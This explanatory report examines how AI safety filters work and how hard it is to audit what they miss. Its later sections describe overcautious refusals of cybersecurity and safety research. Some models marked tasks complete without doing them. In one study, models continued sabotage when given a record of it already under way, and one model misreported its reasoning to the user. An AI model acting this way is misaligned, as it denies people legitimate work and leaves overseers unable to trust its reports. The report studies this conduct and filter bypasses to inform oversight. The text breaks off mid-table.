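# When safety filters suppress the information needed to audit and correct them

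## What safety filters do and what a reviewer needs to see

A safety filter is any mechanism that stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system from giving or processing material that its developer judges dangerous. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude aim their strictest filters at a few severe harms, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers filter partly by training the model, the program that writes the answers, to decline certain requests. They also use separate programs to screen what goes in and what comes out, and set rules about who may use the model for what.

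Safety filters block some harmless work and let some harmful material through. Correcting either error requires evidence that is often itself dangerous, secret or forbidden. A filter, or the rules that protect it, can then keep that evidence from the people whose job is to fix the filter.

### One request through the layers

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on several layers of protection. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring, which is the later analysis of stored traffic. OpenAI gives much the same list in *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single layer is a perfect defense, but together the layers make misuse much harder.

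Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, how the snake venom that led to the blood-pressure drug captopril acts on the body. The question is innocent, but it concerns a toxin, and the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology among the fields where Anthropic blocks a large share of requests.

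What happens next depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. A company can also relax the filters, through a trusted access program, for people whose identity and purpose it has verified. Anthropic has a program for security professionals, and asks applicants to give details about themselves and their organization, describe their work and attest to their security controls. The student is not in a trusted access program, so they get the standard filter.

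The input classifier then checks the question. A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores a request or an answer and triggers a block, a warning or a review. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. On the Fable models, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a sentence the student never typed can cause a block.

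Strong classifiers take a lot of compute to run, so developers often put a lighter screen in front of them. SC Media, a security news outlet, reported that the cyber filter on the original Fable 5 first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and sends only flagged traffic to a classifier for the final decision. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, describes a comparable two-step filter for biology at OpenAI and points out that in any such cascade the strong classifier checks only the traffic that the first screen flags.

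If the question gets through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber tests built to defeat its refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the model in production, so the results measure the model's own refusals and not the whole filter.

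An output classifier screens the answer while the model is writing it, so it can block the answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a lightweight probe monitors the model's internal state throughout the answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system averages the two scores to decide whether to block.

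If a classifier flags the student's venom question, the system will probably fall back to a weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology, and label the answer with that model's name. It simply blocks some other requests. Users cannot always see that a filter has acted, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made one of Fable 5's safeguards visible only after researchers had criticized it. If a person reviews the flag at all, they do so later, and either confirm misuse or clear a false alarm.

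### Counting the errors

Take an invented day on which a filter handles 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 400 (false positives) | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 480 | 99,520 | 100,000 |

A false positive is harmless material that the filter blocks. A miss, or false negative, is harmful material that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful material that the filter blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. This filter blocks only 0.4% of harmless requests, but five out of six blocks are mistakes because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

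Developers can trade misses against false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" reduces misses but increases false positives, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% in testing. The company was less exact about misses, saying it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content.

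The difference in precision arises because computing recall requires knowing the right answers. In Anthropic's test of an early version of its classifiers, which *Exstill* summarizes, 4.4% of 10,000 artificial bypass attempts succeeded, down from 86% without the classifiers, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The testers knew that all 10,000 attempts were attacks. Real traffic has no labels, so the 20 misses in the table are unmarked among the 99,520 requests that the filter passed.

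### What an overseer needs to see

An overseer is anyone whose task is to find and correct a filter's errors. Overseers need to see the rule in force, the material the filter blocked, the material it let through, and the reason for each decision.

Without the rule, nobody can tell whether a block was a malfunction or the intended policy. If Anthropic intends to block all questions about venom, the classifier correctly blocked the student's question, and any objection is to the rule itself. The block was an error if the rule exempts textbook pharmacology. Anthropic publishes a list of the cyber uses it intends to block and allow on Fable 5, and warns that the classifiers may change. A reviewer also needs the version of the rules that applied at the time. Someone investigating a biology block from July 2026 needs the July rules, because the company replaced them in August.

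A record of blocked material has to contain everything the classifier processed, because the trigger may be in an attached file rather than in the question. A reviewer can use that record to count false positives. False negatives appear only in the material the filter let through, which is much larger in volume and consists almost entirely of other people's harmless, private content.

Anthropic gives customers who build on Claude some information about why a request was refused, enough to send the request to another model but too little to diagnose a fault. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, describes a response with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category. Anthropic also uses the same "refusal" signal for classifier blocks and for the model's own refusals, so a customer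 who sees an empty category field may be unable to tell which layer acted.

Some outsiders get much more. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports giving two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), access to the classifiers' scores, detailed content rules, documents on how the safeguards fit together, and models with and without protection for testing.

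Few overseers can both see a fault in a filter and correct it. The developer's staff can retrain the filter. CAISI and AISI find weaknesses and report them to Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and the company makes the changes. A private auditor depends even more on the developer's consent. A court can order a company to produce records, but only after someone has brought a case.

Governments can also restrict access to an entire model. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber filter. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The government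 could take the model off the market, but only Anthropic could repair the filter. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding work more often.

### The report that the filter blocks

Suppose the filter misses something. A user asks about laboratory safety, and the answer includes usable instructions for making a poison. The user pastes the passage into a new message and asks the assistant for help reporting it to the developer. The input classifier detects the instructions and blocks the message.

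A filter that blocks a user's report for quoting harmful instructions is working as intended, because the rule forbids the system to process such instructions and they are just as dangerous inside quotation marks. The filter can miss a passage in an answer and then catch it in a report because separate classifiers may check answers and questions, and because a classifier scores a passage together with the text around it. If the user deletes the quotation, the report goes through, but it then contains only the claim that something harmful appeared, which gives the developer's staff little help in working out what failed. The developer cannot simply exempt reports, since it would then have to establish which messages really are reports.

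Commercial services reduce the problem by accepting reports outside the conversation. Anthropic offers a feedback button and, for bypasses of Fable 5's cyber filter, a submission program on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. OpenAI has a thumbs-down control and a support desk. These channels still work better for complaints that would loosen a filter than for complaints that would tighten it. Someone reporting a miss has to send the dangerous text itself, whereas someone contesting a false positive can in principle send the full text, because it is harmless by definition. Even so, OpenAI asks users contesting false positives for "a brief, redacted description of the task" to keep private data out of the complaint.

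The same thing can happen to investigators who have no complaint about a filter. Andrew Ng describes an example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). In July 2026, an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with a commercial model, the model refused on safety grounds.

### Three ways to lose the evidence

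Evidence about a filter's errors can be missing because nobody recorded it, because someone withholds the record, or because the rules forbid gathering it. These causes need different remedies. Legal protection for testers, for example, cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

When a classifier blocks a request before the model answers, there is no answer to inspect, and an overseer can only guess whether it would have been harmful. When the model does answer, a reviewer can inspect the exchange only if it was stored, and some business customers use AI services under zero data retention terms, which means the developer keeps nothing. Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention with Fable 5. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange alone and then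 discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. Anthropic has since announced a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until that system is ready.

In other cases the record exists, but its holder withholds it. Astra's system card summarizes an internal report on safeguards, and OpenAI left out details it considered unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. Anthropic's new storage system can put evidence out of Anthropic's own reach. Automated monitoring still checks the traffic, but the flags go straight to the customer, whose staff decide whether each one is misuse or a false positive, without any Anthropic employee having to look. This protects bank records and legal files, but the people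 who can retrain the filter may never learn which of its flags were wrong.

Finally, the rules may stop an overseer from collecting evidence. An outside researcher who wants to measure how many harmful requests a filter misses has to send such requests and see which ones get an answer, and this looks like misuse to the company. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy. OpenAI may respond to a high volume of risky requests by temporarily running additional checks on everything the account sends. The researcher then keeps the account but is no longer testing the filter that applies to ordinary users.

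## Why a filter's own records do not show what it missed

A developer can attack its own filter without being banned, and it has traffic that outside researchers never see. But if its staff review only what the filter flagged, they cannot learn how much harmful material it missed.

Suppose a filter handles 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 5,000 requests, and 800 of those are harmful. Reviewers read all 5,000 and judge every one correctly. They can now calculate the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful:

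precision = 800 ÷ 5,000 = 16%

For recall they need a number they do not have:

recall = 800 ÷ (800 + misses)

The filter missed 200 harmful requests, so its recall is 80%, but those 200 are among 995,000 requests that nobody has read. If it had missed 20,000 instead, its recall would be below 4%, and the reviewers would still have the same 5,000 flagged requests and the same precision of 16%.

### The same problem in medicine

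Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes analyzed it in 1983. Doctors send patients with abnormal screening results for a biopsy and send most of the others home, so they learn who has the disease mostly among patients the test has flagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that doctors who verify only positive results will overestimate the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall. If they biopsy no one who tested negative, they find no missed cases, and the calculated sensitivity is 100% however many cases the test missed. Likewise, a developer that reviews only flagged requests will calculate 100% recall however many harmful requests its filter missed.

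This problem affects precision less. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that predictive values, the medical counterpart of precision, stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. Reviewers of a filter break that condition if they start with accounts that already look suspicious, because they will find more real misuse than they would in a random sample of flags.

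Begg and Greenes also devised a correction, which works if doctors biopsy at least some patients with normal results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Another 40 of the 400 patients with normal images have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients, imaging caught 50 cancers out of 55, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

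- abnormal images: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers
- normal images: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers
- corrected sensitivity: 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The same formula gives a filter's recall. Let F be the number of flagged requests and U the number of unflagged ones. Reviewers check f of the flagged requests and find a harmful ones, then check u of the unflagged requests and find b:

estimated recall = (F × a/f) ÷ (F × a/f + U × b/u)

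If the reviewers check no unflagged requests, u is zero and the formula has no answer. If they check some, the estimate depends heavily on b, which is usually tiny. In the imaging example, Cronin and Vickers show that corrected sensitivity is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two missed cancers, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also re-examined a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no false negatives among its 435 participants. A single false negative would have cut that figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate for screening programs, because those programs are designed to produce few false negatives. Safety filters are designed to do the same, so the sensitivity of a better filter is harder to estimate.

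### When the outcome never happens

Computer scientists study a related difficulty called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that person, so anyone testing a program that predicts failures to appear has outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

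A missed cancer differs from the jailed defendant's case because the cancer exists whether or not a doctor looks for it, and a later biopsy can find it. A filter's misses are like the cancer because the exchange took place and a reviewer with the log can read it. When the filter blocks a request before the model answers, the case is more like the defendant's, since there is no answer to judge.

One way around selective labels is to compare decision-makers who disagree. If a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant whom a strict judge would jail, the court sees some of the missing outcomes. A developer could similarly run a stricter copy of its filter in the background and review the requests that only the stricter copy flags.

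*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard methods for correcting a biased sample often cannot handle selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. These methods typically give extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones, so they need some labeled cases of every kind. A filter with a fixed threshold provides none from below the threshold. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps by treating decisions as correct when experts consistently agree on them. For a safety filter, the equivalent would be to count everything it confidently passes as harmless, which assumes that the most worrying misses, the confident ones, never happen.

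### Reading a random sample

The direct remedy is to have people read some of the traffic that the filter passed. Suppose reviewers in the running example pick 1,000 of the 995,000 unflagged requests at random. Each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a miss, so the chance that the reviewers find no misses at all is

(1 − 200/995,000)^1,000 ≈ 82%

A filter may miss many harmful requests even if an audit finds none in a sample of the unflagged ones. The statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how common these misses could be. If a share p of the unflagged requests are misses, a sample of n contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. For a sample of 1,000 requests that is 0.3%, or 2,985 misses among 995,000. Recall could then be as low as 800 ÷ (800 + 2,985), or 21%, so after a month of filtering and an audit that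 found no misses, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the filter catches at least about a fifth of the harmful requests.

If the reviewers do find something, each miss stands for 995 others like it, because they read one unflagged request in 995. The correction formula then gives these results:

| Misses found in 1,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in all | Estimated recall |
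|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 995 | 45% |
| 2 | 2% | 1,990 | 29% |

The true recall of 80% is not in the table, and no result of an audit this small could give that estimate. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged requests to find even ten misses on average. At two minutes each, that would take one person roughly ten months of full-time work.

### Sampling near the threshold

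Reviewers can find more misses by checking requests that scored just below the filter's threshold for a flag, where many of the misses should be. Suppose that the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged requests, 49,750 in all, contain 160 of the 200 misses. If reviewers check 5,000 of these requests at random, they will find about 16 misses. The same number of checks spread over all the unflagged traffic would find about one.

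Because the reviewers have deliberately looked where misses are common, they cannot apply the rate they find to everything else. They need to weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = the sum, over all misses found, of 1 ÷ (chance of selection)

Each request near the threshold had about a one in ten chance (5,000/49,750) of being sampled. Each miss found therefore represents 9.95 misses, and the 16 found give an estimate of 159, close to the true 160. With sampling error, the plausible range is about 90 to 260. If there were no misses further below the threshold, recall would be between 76% and 90%, which is far more useful to know than "at least 21%".

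But the other 945,250 requests, which have lower scores, contain 40 misses, and a further random sample of 1,000 of them will include none about 96% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with as many as 2,836 misses there, so recall could again be as low as about 21%. Sampling near the threshold gives the developer plenty of errors to learn from, but it does little to rule out a large number of misses with low scores.

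Those low-scoring misses may be the most important. An ambiguous question about a toxin probably scores near the threshold, while a successfully disguised request gets a low score. Reviewers who check only requests near the threshold will therefore learn mostly how the filter handles ambiguity, and much less about how well it resists deliberate evasion.

Some filters already sort traffic in a way that would suit such an audit. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sent about 5.5% of traffic to its stronger second classifier and flagged only 0.05%. An auditor could sample heavily from the traffic that the second classifier examined and passed. Only the lightweight probe checked the remaining traffic, roughly 94.5%, so an auditor would need to sample it separately.

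### Using a second detector

Another approach, borrowed from wildlife biology, is capture–recapture. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 80% of the fish in a later catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake. To apply this to a filter, a developer runs a second detector over the same traffic and has people confirm its findings. If the filter catches A harmful requests, the second detector catches B, and C requests appear on both lists, then

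estimated harmful requests = A × B ÷ C

Suppose the second detector finds 500 harmful requests in the running example, and the filter had flagged 400 of them. The estimate is 800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000, which is correct, and nobody had to read a random sample of harmless conversations.

The method assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 150 of the 1,000 harmful requests are of a kind that neither detector recognizes. The filter still catches 800 and the second detector 500, but all of these come from the other 850, so about 471 appear on both lists. The estimated total falls to about 850, which leaves out the 150 that neither detector recognizes, and the filter's recall appears to be 94% instead of 80%. Conversely, a second detector built to find what the filter misses will overlap with it less, so the developer will overestimate the number of misses.

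AI classifiers are likely to share blind spots, because developers often train them on similar data from the same written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test of this on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The scores of two separately run classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe that reads the main model's internal state, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. A classifier and a probe are therefore a better pair for avoiding shared blind spots. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will fail in different places, but this cannot help where the policy behind both has a gap.

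OpenAI has published one comparison of this type, for a system that monitors its own coding agents for misbehavior. According to IT Brief UK, the company said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. A capture–recapture estimate based on this result would be zero misses. That estimate may be too low, because employees tend to report conspicuous behavior, which a monitor is also likely to catch. It would also be uncertain if there were few reports. If there were 30, for example, a monitor that misses almost one case in ten could still have flagged them all.

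### What developers have published

Developers have mainly published figures on how often a filter acts on real traffic and how much it catches in tests whose answers they already know.

Anthropic's first classifiers, from 2025, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, so the increase was about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next version, measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored live requests without acting on the scores.

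The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, but Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". If harmful queries are rare enough, the two rates will be nearly equal, but only a review of the flagged queries could confirm this. The summary also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper's comparison table gives 0.073% for its build of the older design, which would make the drop about a third.

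We can learn little about a filter's recall from its flag rate, even if that rate is exact. A filter that flags 0.05% of a million requests flags 500. It missed at least half of the harmful requests if there were 1,000, as in the running example, but could have caught them all if there were only 100. Anthropic's evidence on misses comes from red-teaming, in which testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the filter is hard to beat, but the number of weaknesses hired attackers find per attempt cannot be converted into the share of real misuse that the filter misses.

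Fable 5's filters act far more often. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the Fable 5 filters cover more subjects. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries on the model.

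The company's later 85% cut in biology fallbacks helped users, but a fall in flags can hide a loss of recall. Suppose the developer in the running example narrows its filter so that it flags 750 requests instead of 5,000, also a cut of 85%, and 700 of these are harmful. Precision rises from 16% to 93%, and far fewer users complain. But recall falls from 80% to 70%, because the filter misses 100 more harmful requests, which nobody reads. Anthropic tested its new biology classifier on harmful content before release, and records of flagged traffic could not have replaced that test.

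OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports recall figures for a two-step biology filter, but they come from constructed tests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, with 96% recall and 74% precision. A slower reasoning model then checks those conversations for dangerous content, with 84% recall and 65% precision. If both recall figures held for harmful requests in real traffic, the two steps together would catch about 80% of them.

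There is no good reason to expect the recall and precision that OpenAI measured to match those in ordinary use. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. Ordinary harmful requests may be easier to catch, in which case the true recall is higher. But the test could include only the earlier misses that someone had discovered, so the true recall could also be lower. Precision would differ too, because it falls when harmful requests make up a smaller share of the total. OpenAI also produced these results for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because it was reusing the same filter models.

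For Astra, OpenAI built its test from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and artificial examples of behavior it had not seen in use. This mixture includes more kinds of cases, but it still does not reflect how often each kind of request occurs. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested Astra with its filters on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. These results show both kinds of error because SecureBio had decided in advance which requests should be refused.

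A high figure can also come from a very narrow test. Anthropic says its repaired cyber filter for Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. That is recall on one known technique. None of these figures, from either company, estimates recall on ordinary traffic.

### Auditing without reading everyone's conversations

To make such an estimate, someone has to read stored conversations, nearly all of them innocent. In a random sample from the running example, reviewers would read almost 5,000 harmless requests for every miss they found. If they sampled only near the threshold, they would read about 310. This is better for privacy overall, but it concentrates the intrusion on people who ask sensitive questions for good reasons, such as nurses and security engineers.

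Some customers refuse any storage, which leaves the developer with none of their requests to sample. When business customers have a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI screens GPT-5's answers for dangerous biology and chemistry as they pass through, but does not keep them. It can act on what the filter catches at the time, but it cannot go back later to look for what the filter missed. If 300,000 of the million requests in the example came from such customers, the best possible audit would cover the other 700,000, and the developer would have to guess whether the two groups contain misuse at the same rate. The rates might well differ. A company under contract is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous user, but its product may pass along requests from thousands of people whom the developer cannot identify.

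Missing records also make patterns harder to detect. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks Astra for actions the user did not authorize. Some requests reach the monitor without a lasting conversation identifier, so it cannot link them into a sequence and may process them only as individual steps. Because of its retention commitments, OpenAI also cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation.

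When someone reports a new way around a filter, the developer can search old traffic to see whether others have used it, but only as far back as the traffic has been kept. With the 30 days of storage that Anthropic requires for Fable 5, a search in December would miss anything from October.

A developer could still learn something without keeping the text of conversations. If it stored only the filter's scores, it could count the requests that came close to the threshold but could not tell how many were harmful. It could also have a second model check each conversation before deletion and keep only the verdict. That would give a count of suspected misses, but no person could check the verdicts afterward, and the second model might miss the same kinds of requests as the filter.

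Artificial requests avoid the privacy problem. A developer can write harmful requests, mix them into the traffic and count how many the filter catches. Developers tested a classifier for nuclear questions in a similar way, using synthetic prompts. Since the developer knows which requests it planted, it can calculate recall exactly for that set. How well the figure applies to real misuse depends on how closely the planted requests resemble what attackers send, and unnoticed attacks are the hardest to imitate.

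## When models refuse the people who investigate and test them

People who test a filter or investigate an attack often need a model to read or write dangerous material. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish their requests from an attacker's, so it may block them too.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that cybersecurity filters should judge the content of a request and disregard its stated purpose, because attackers can lie about what they are doing. The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, give an example in which three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions after a different introduction. To avoid such inconsistencies, they would rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack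 the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

Under this scheme, a model might answer or refuse an investigator's request. Suppose a company asks a model to explain the commands an intruder ran on its servers last night. The explanation would help the defenders and add little to an attack that has already happened, which counts in favor of answering. But legitimate users rarely submit the full record of a break-in, which counts against answering. An attacker could also submit a very similar record of a failed attempt and ask what went wrong.

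### Refusals of security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse real cybersecurity defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The study counted both outright refusals and vague answers that left out the useful details. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

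The models refused most often when the work was closest to an attack. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyze malware and 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident, but none of the requests to analyze logs. The highest rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, which means removing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

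Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program that used only the presence of attack-related words and statements of authorization did little better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning did much better. The researchers conclude that the models go beyond matching keywords and refuse prompts that resemble harmful requests in meaning, as many defensive prompts inevitably do.

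Students who said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than students who did not (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate them with attackers who falsely claim authorization. Students may also have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for riskier things. To check this, the researchers rewrote prompts without the statements, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may accept it on another try.

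The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined attack-related words with a statement of authorization. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, too few to support a firm conclusion. But *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a separate 2025 experiment with a similar result. Four models had to turn 100 harmful queries into harmless ones, and some refused more often when the instructions included the phrase "for AI safety research".

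### Refusals of safety research

The UK AI Security Institute found a different type of refusal while testing whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview.

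Each test was a simulation. A second AI model set the task, played the part of the user and invented the results when the tested model ran a command. The researchers built the scenarios by varying four factors:

- **Motivation:** Some research concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, changing its values, or stopping it from reporting wrongdoing where there was none. Other research had ordinary goals, such as improving a model's mathematics.
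- **Activity:** The tested model might generate training data, summarize experiments or choose a monitoring system.
- **Replacement threat:** The research could target the tested model itself or a different model.
- **Autonomy:** The tested model worked either alone or with a user.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a subset of them judged every flag to be a false alarm. Usually the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something in a less than ideal way. The grader may also have missed some sabotage, because without a confirmed case the researchers had little to calibrate it against. They also warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

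In testing, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to do the research at all. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The motivation for the research mattered most, with far more refusals of safety research than of ordinary research. Whether the research targeted the tested model made no overall difference. Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly less when it could reason before answering. In its reasoning, it sometimes considered refusing, then concluded that it was overthinking the task.

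The two models gave three main reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, saying, for instance, that a model's self-preservation was valid in some circumstances or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. When the research would change the tested model, they sometimes said that an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. They also called some tasks too broad, especially those affecting models already in use, and offered recommendations instead.

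Some of this caution is sensible. A developer might well want a model to ask for human approval before altering the data that will train its successor. The first reason for refusing is more troubling for anyone who has to correct a model. If a model wrongly reports innocent users to the authorities, its developer needs research on how to stop it, and an assistant that treats such reports as important may refuse to help. The models refused these tasks because of the research's purpose, not because the text itself was dangerous, as a poison recipe would be. A filter that takes purpose into account can therefore obstruct an overseer too.

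These tests do not show how often such refusals happen in normal research. Souly and colleagues chose safety topics that had already produced unusual behavior in earlier versions of the two Claude models. The AI model running the simulation also had instructions to look for misbehavior, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to solve students' homework. When the researchers removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more often.

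Refusals were harder to notice when the models worked alone. The models had a tool to signal that a task was complete, and both Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. They sometimes did the work after two or three reminders from the simulation to continue. A company that ran such an assistant unattended and checked only whether it had marked its tasks as complete could mistake a refusal for a finished experiment.

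The researchers also met two refusals in their own work. In the first, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the study's scenarios, and the model declined to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In the second, a researcher was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 objected that this would trick models about their situation and make evaluations less trustworthy. It complied after the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the explanation. Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal, though they occurred outside a simulation, during work at a government body that tests these models.

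### Fewer refusals in newer models

The institute had shared early results from these tests in November 2025, and in April 2026 it published a follow-up by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The follow-up tested four newer Claude models on 297 scenarios that each required the model to complete a whole task alone. Two of the models, Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, almost never refused. A developer can therefore train a model that seldom declines safety research. The follow-up included no OpenAI model, and its scenarios were not identical to the earlier ones, so it cannot measure the improvement exactly.

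Fewer refusals did not always mean finished work, because every model in the follow-up sometimes completed only part of its task. When a model refuses openly, a researcher knows to use another model or do the work by hand, but they can mistake a partly finished experiment for a complete one.

Kirk and colleagues again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. They also asked the models to continue from records of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while the Opus 4.7 version never did. According to UK AISI, what Mythos Preview told the user did not match its own reasoning in 65% of the cases where it actively continued sabotage after earlier reasoning about it. All four models could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may behave better in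 tests than in real use.

A later study suggests that the remaining refusals do little damage to safety research. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether AI models show concern for one another. As part of this, they asked five models to write code for experiments that might distress or deceive another model, and judged how much safety research would lose if a model declined each request. The table gives the share of requests that three of the models declined, either by refusing outright or by removing the part they objected to and telling the user.

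| Experiment requested | Cost to safety research if declined | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether pressure makes a model cheat more | High | 0% | 0% | 0% |
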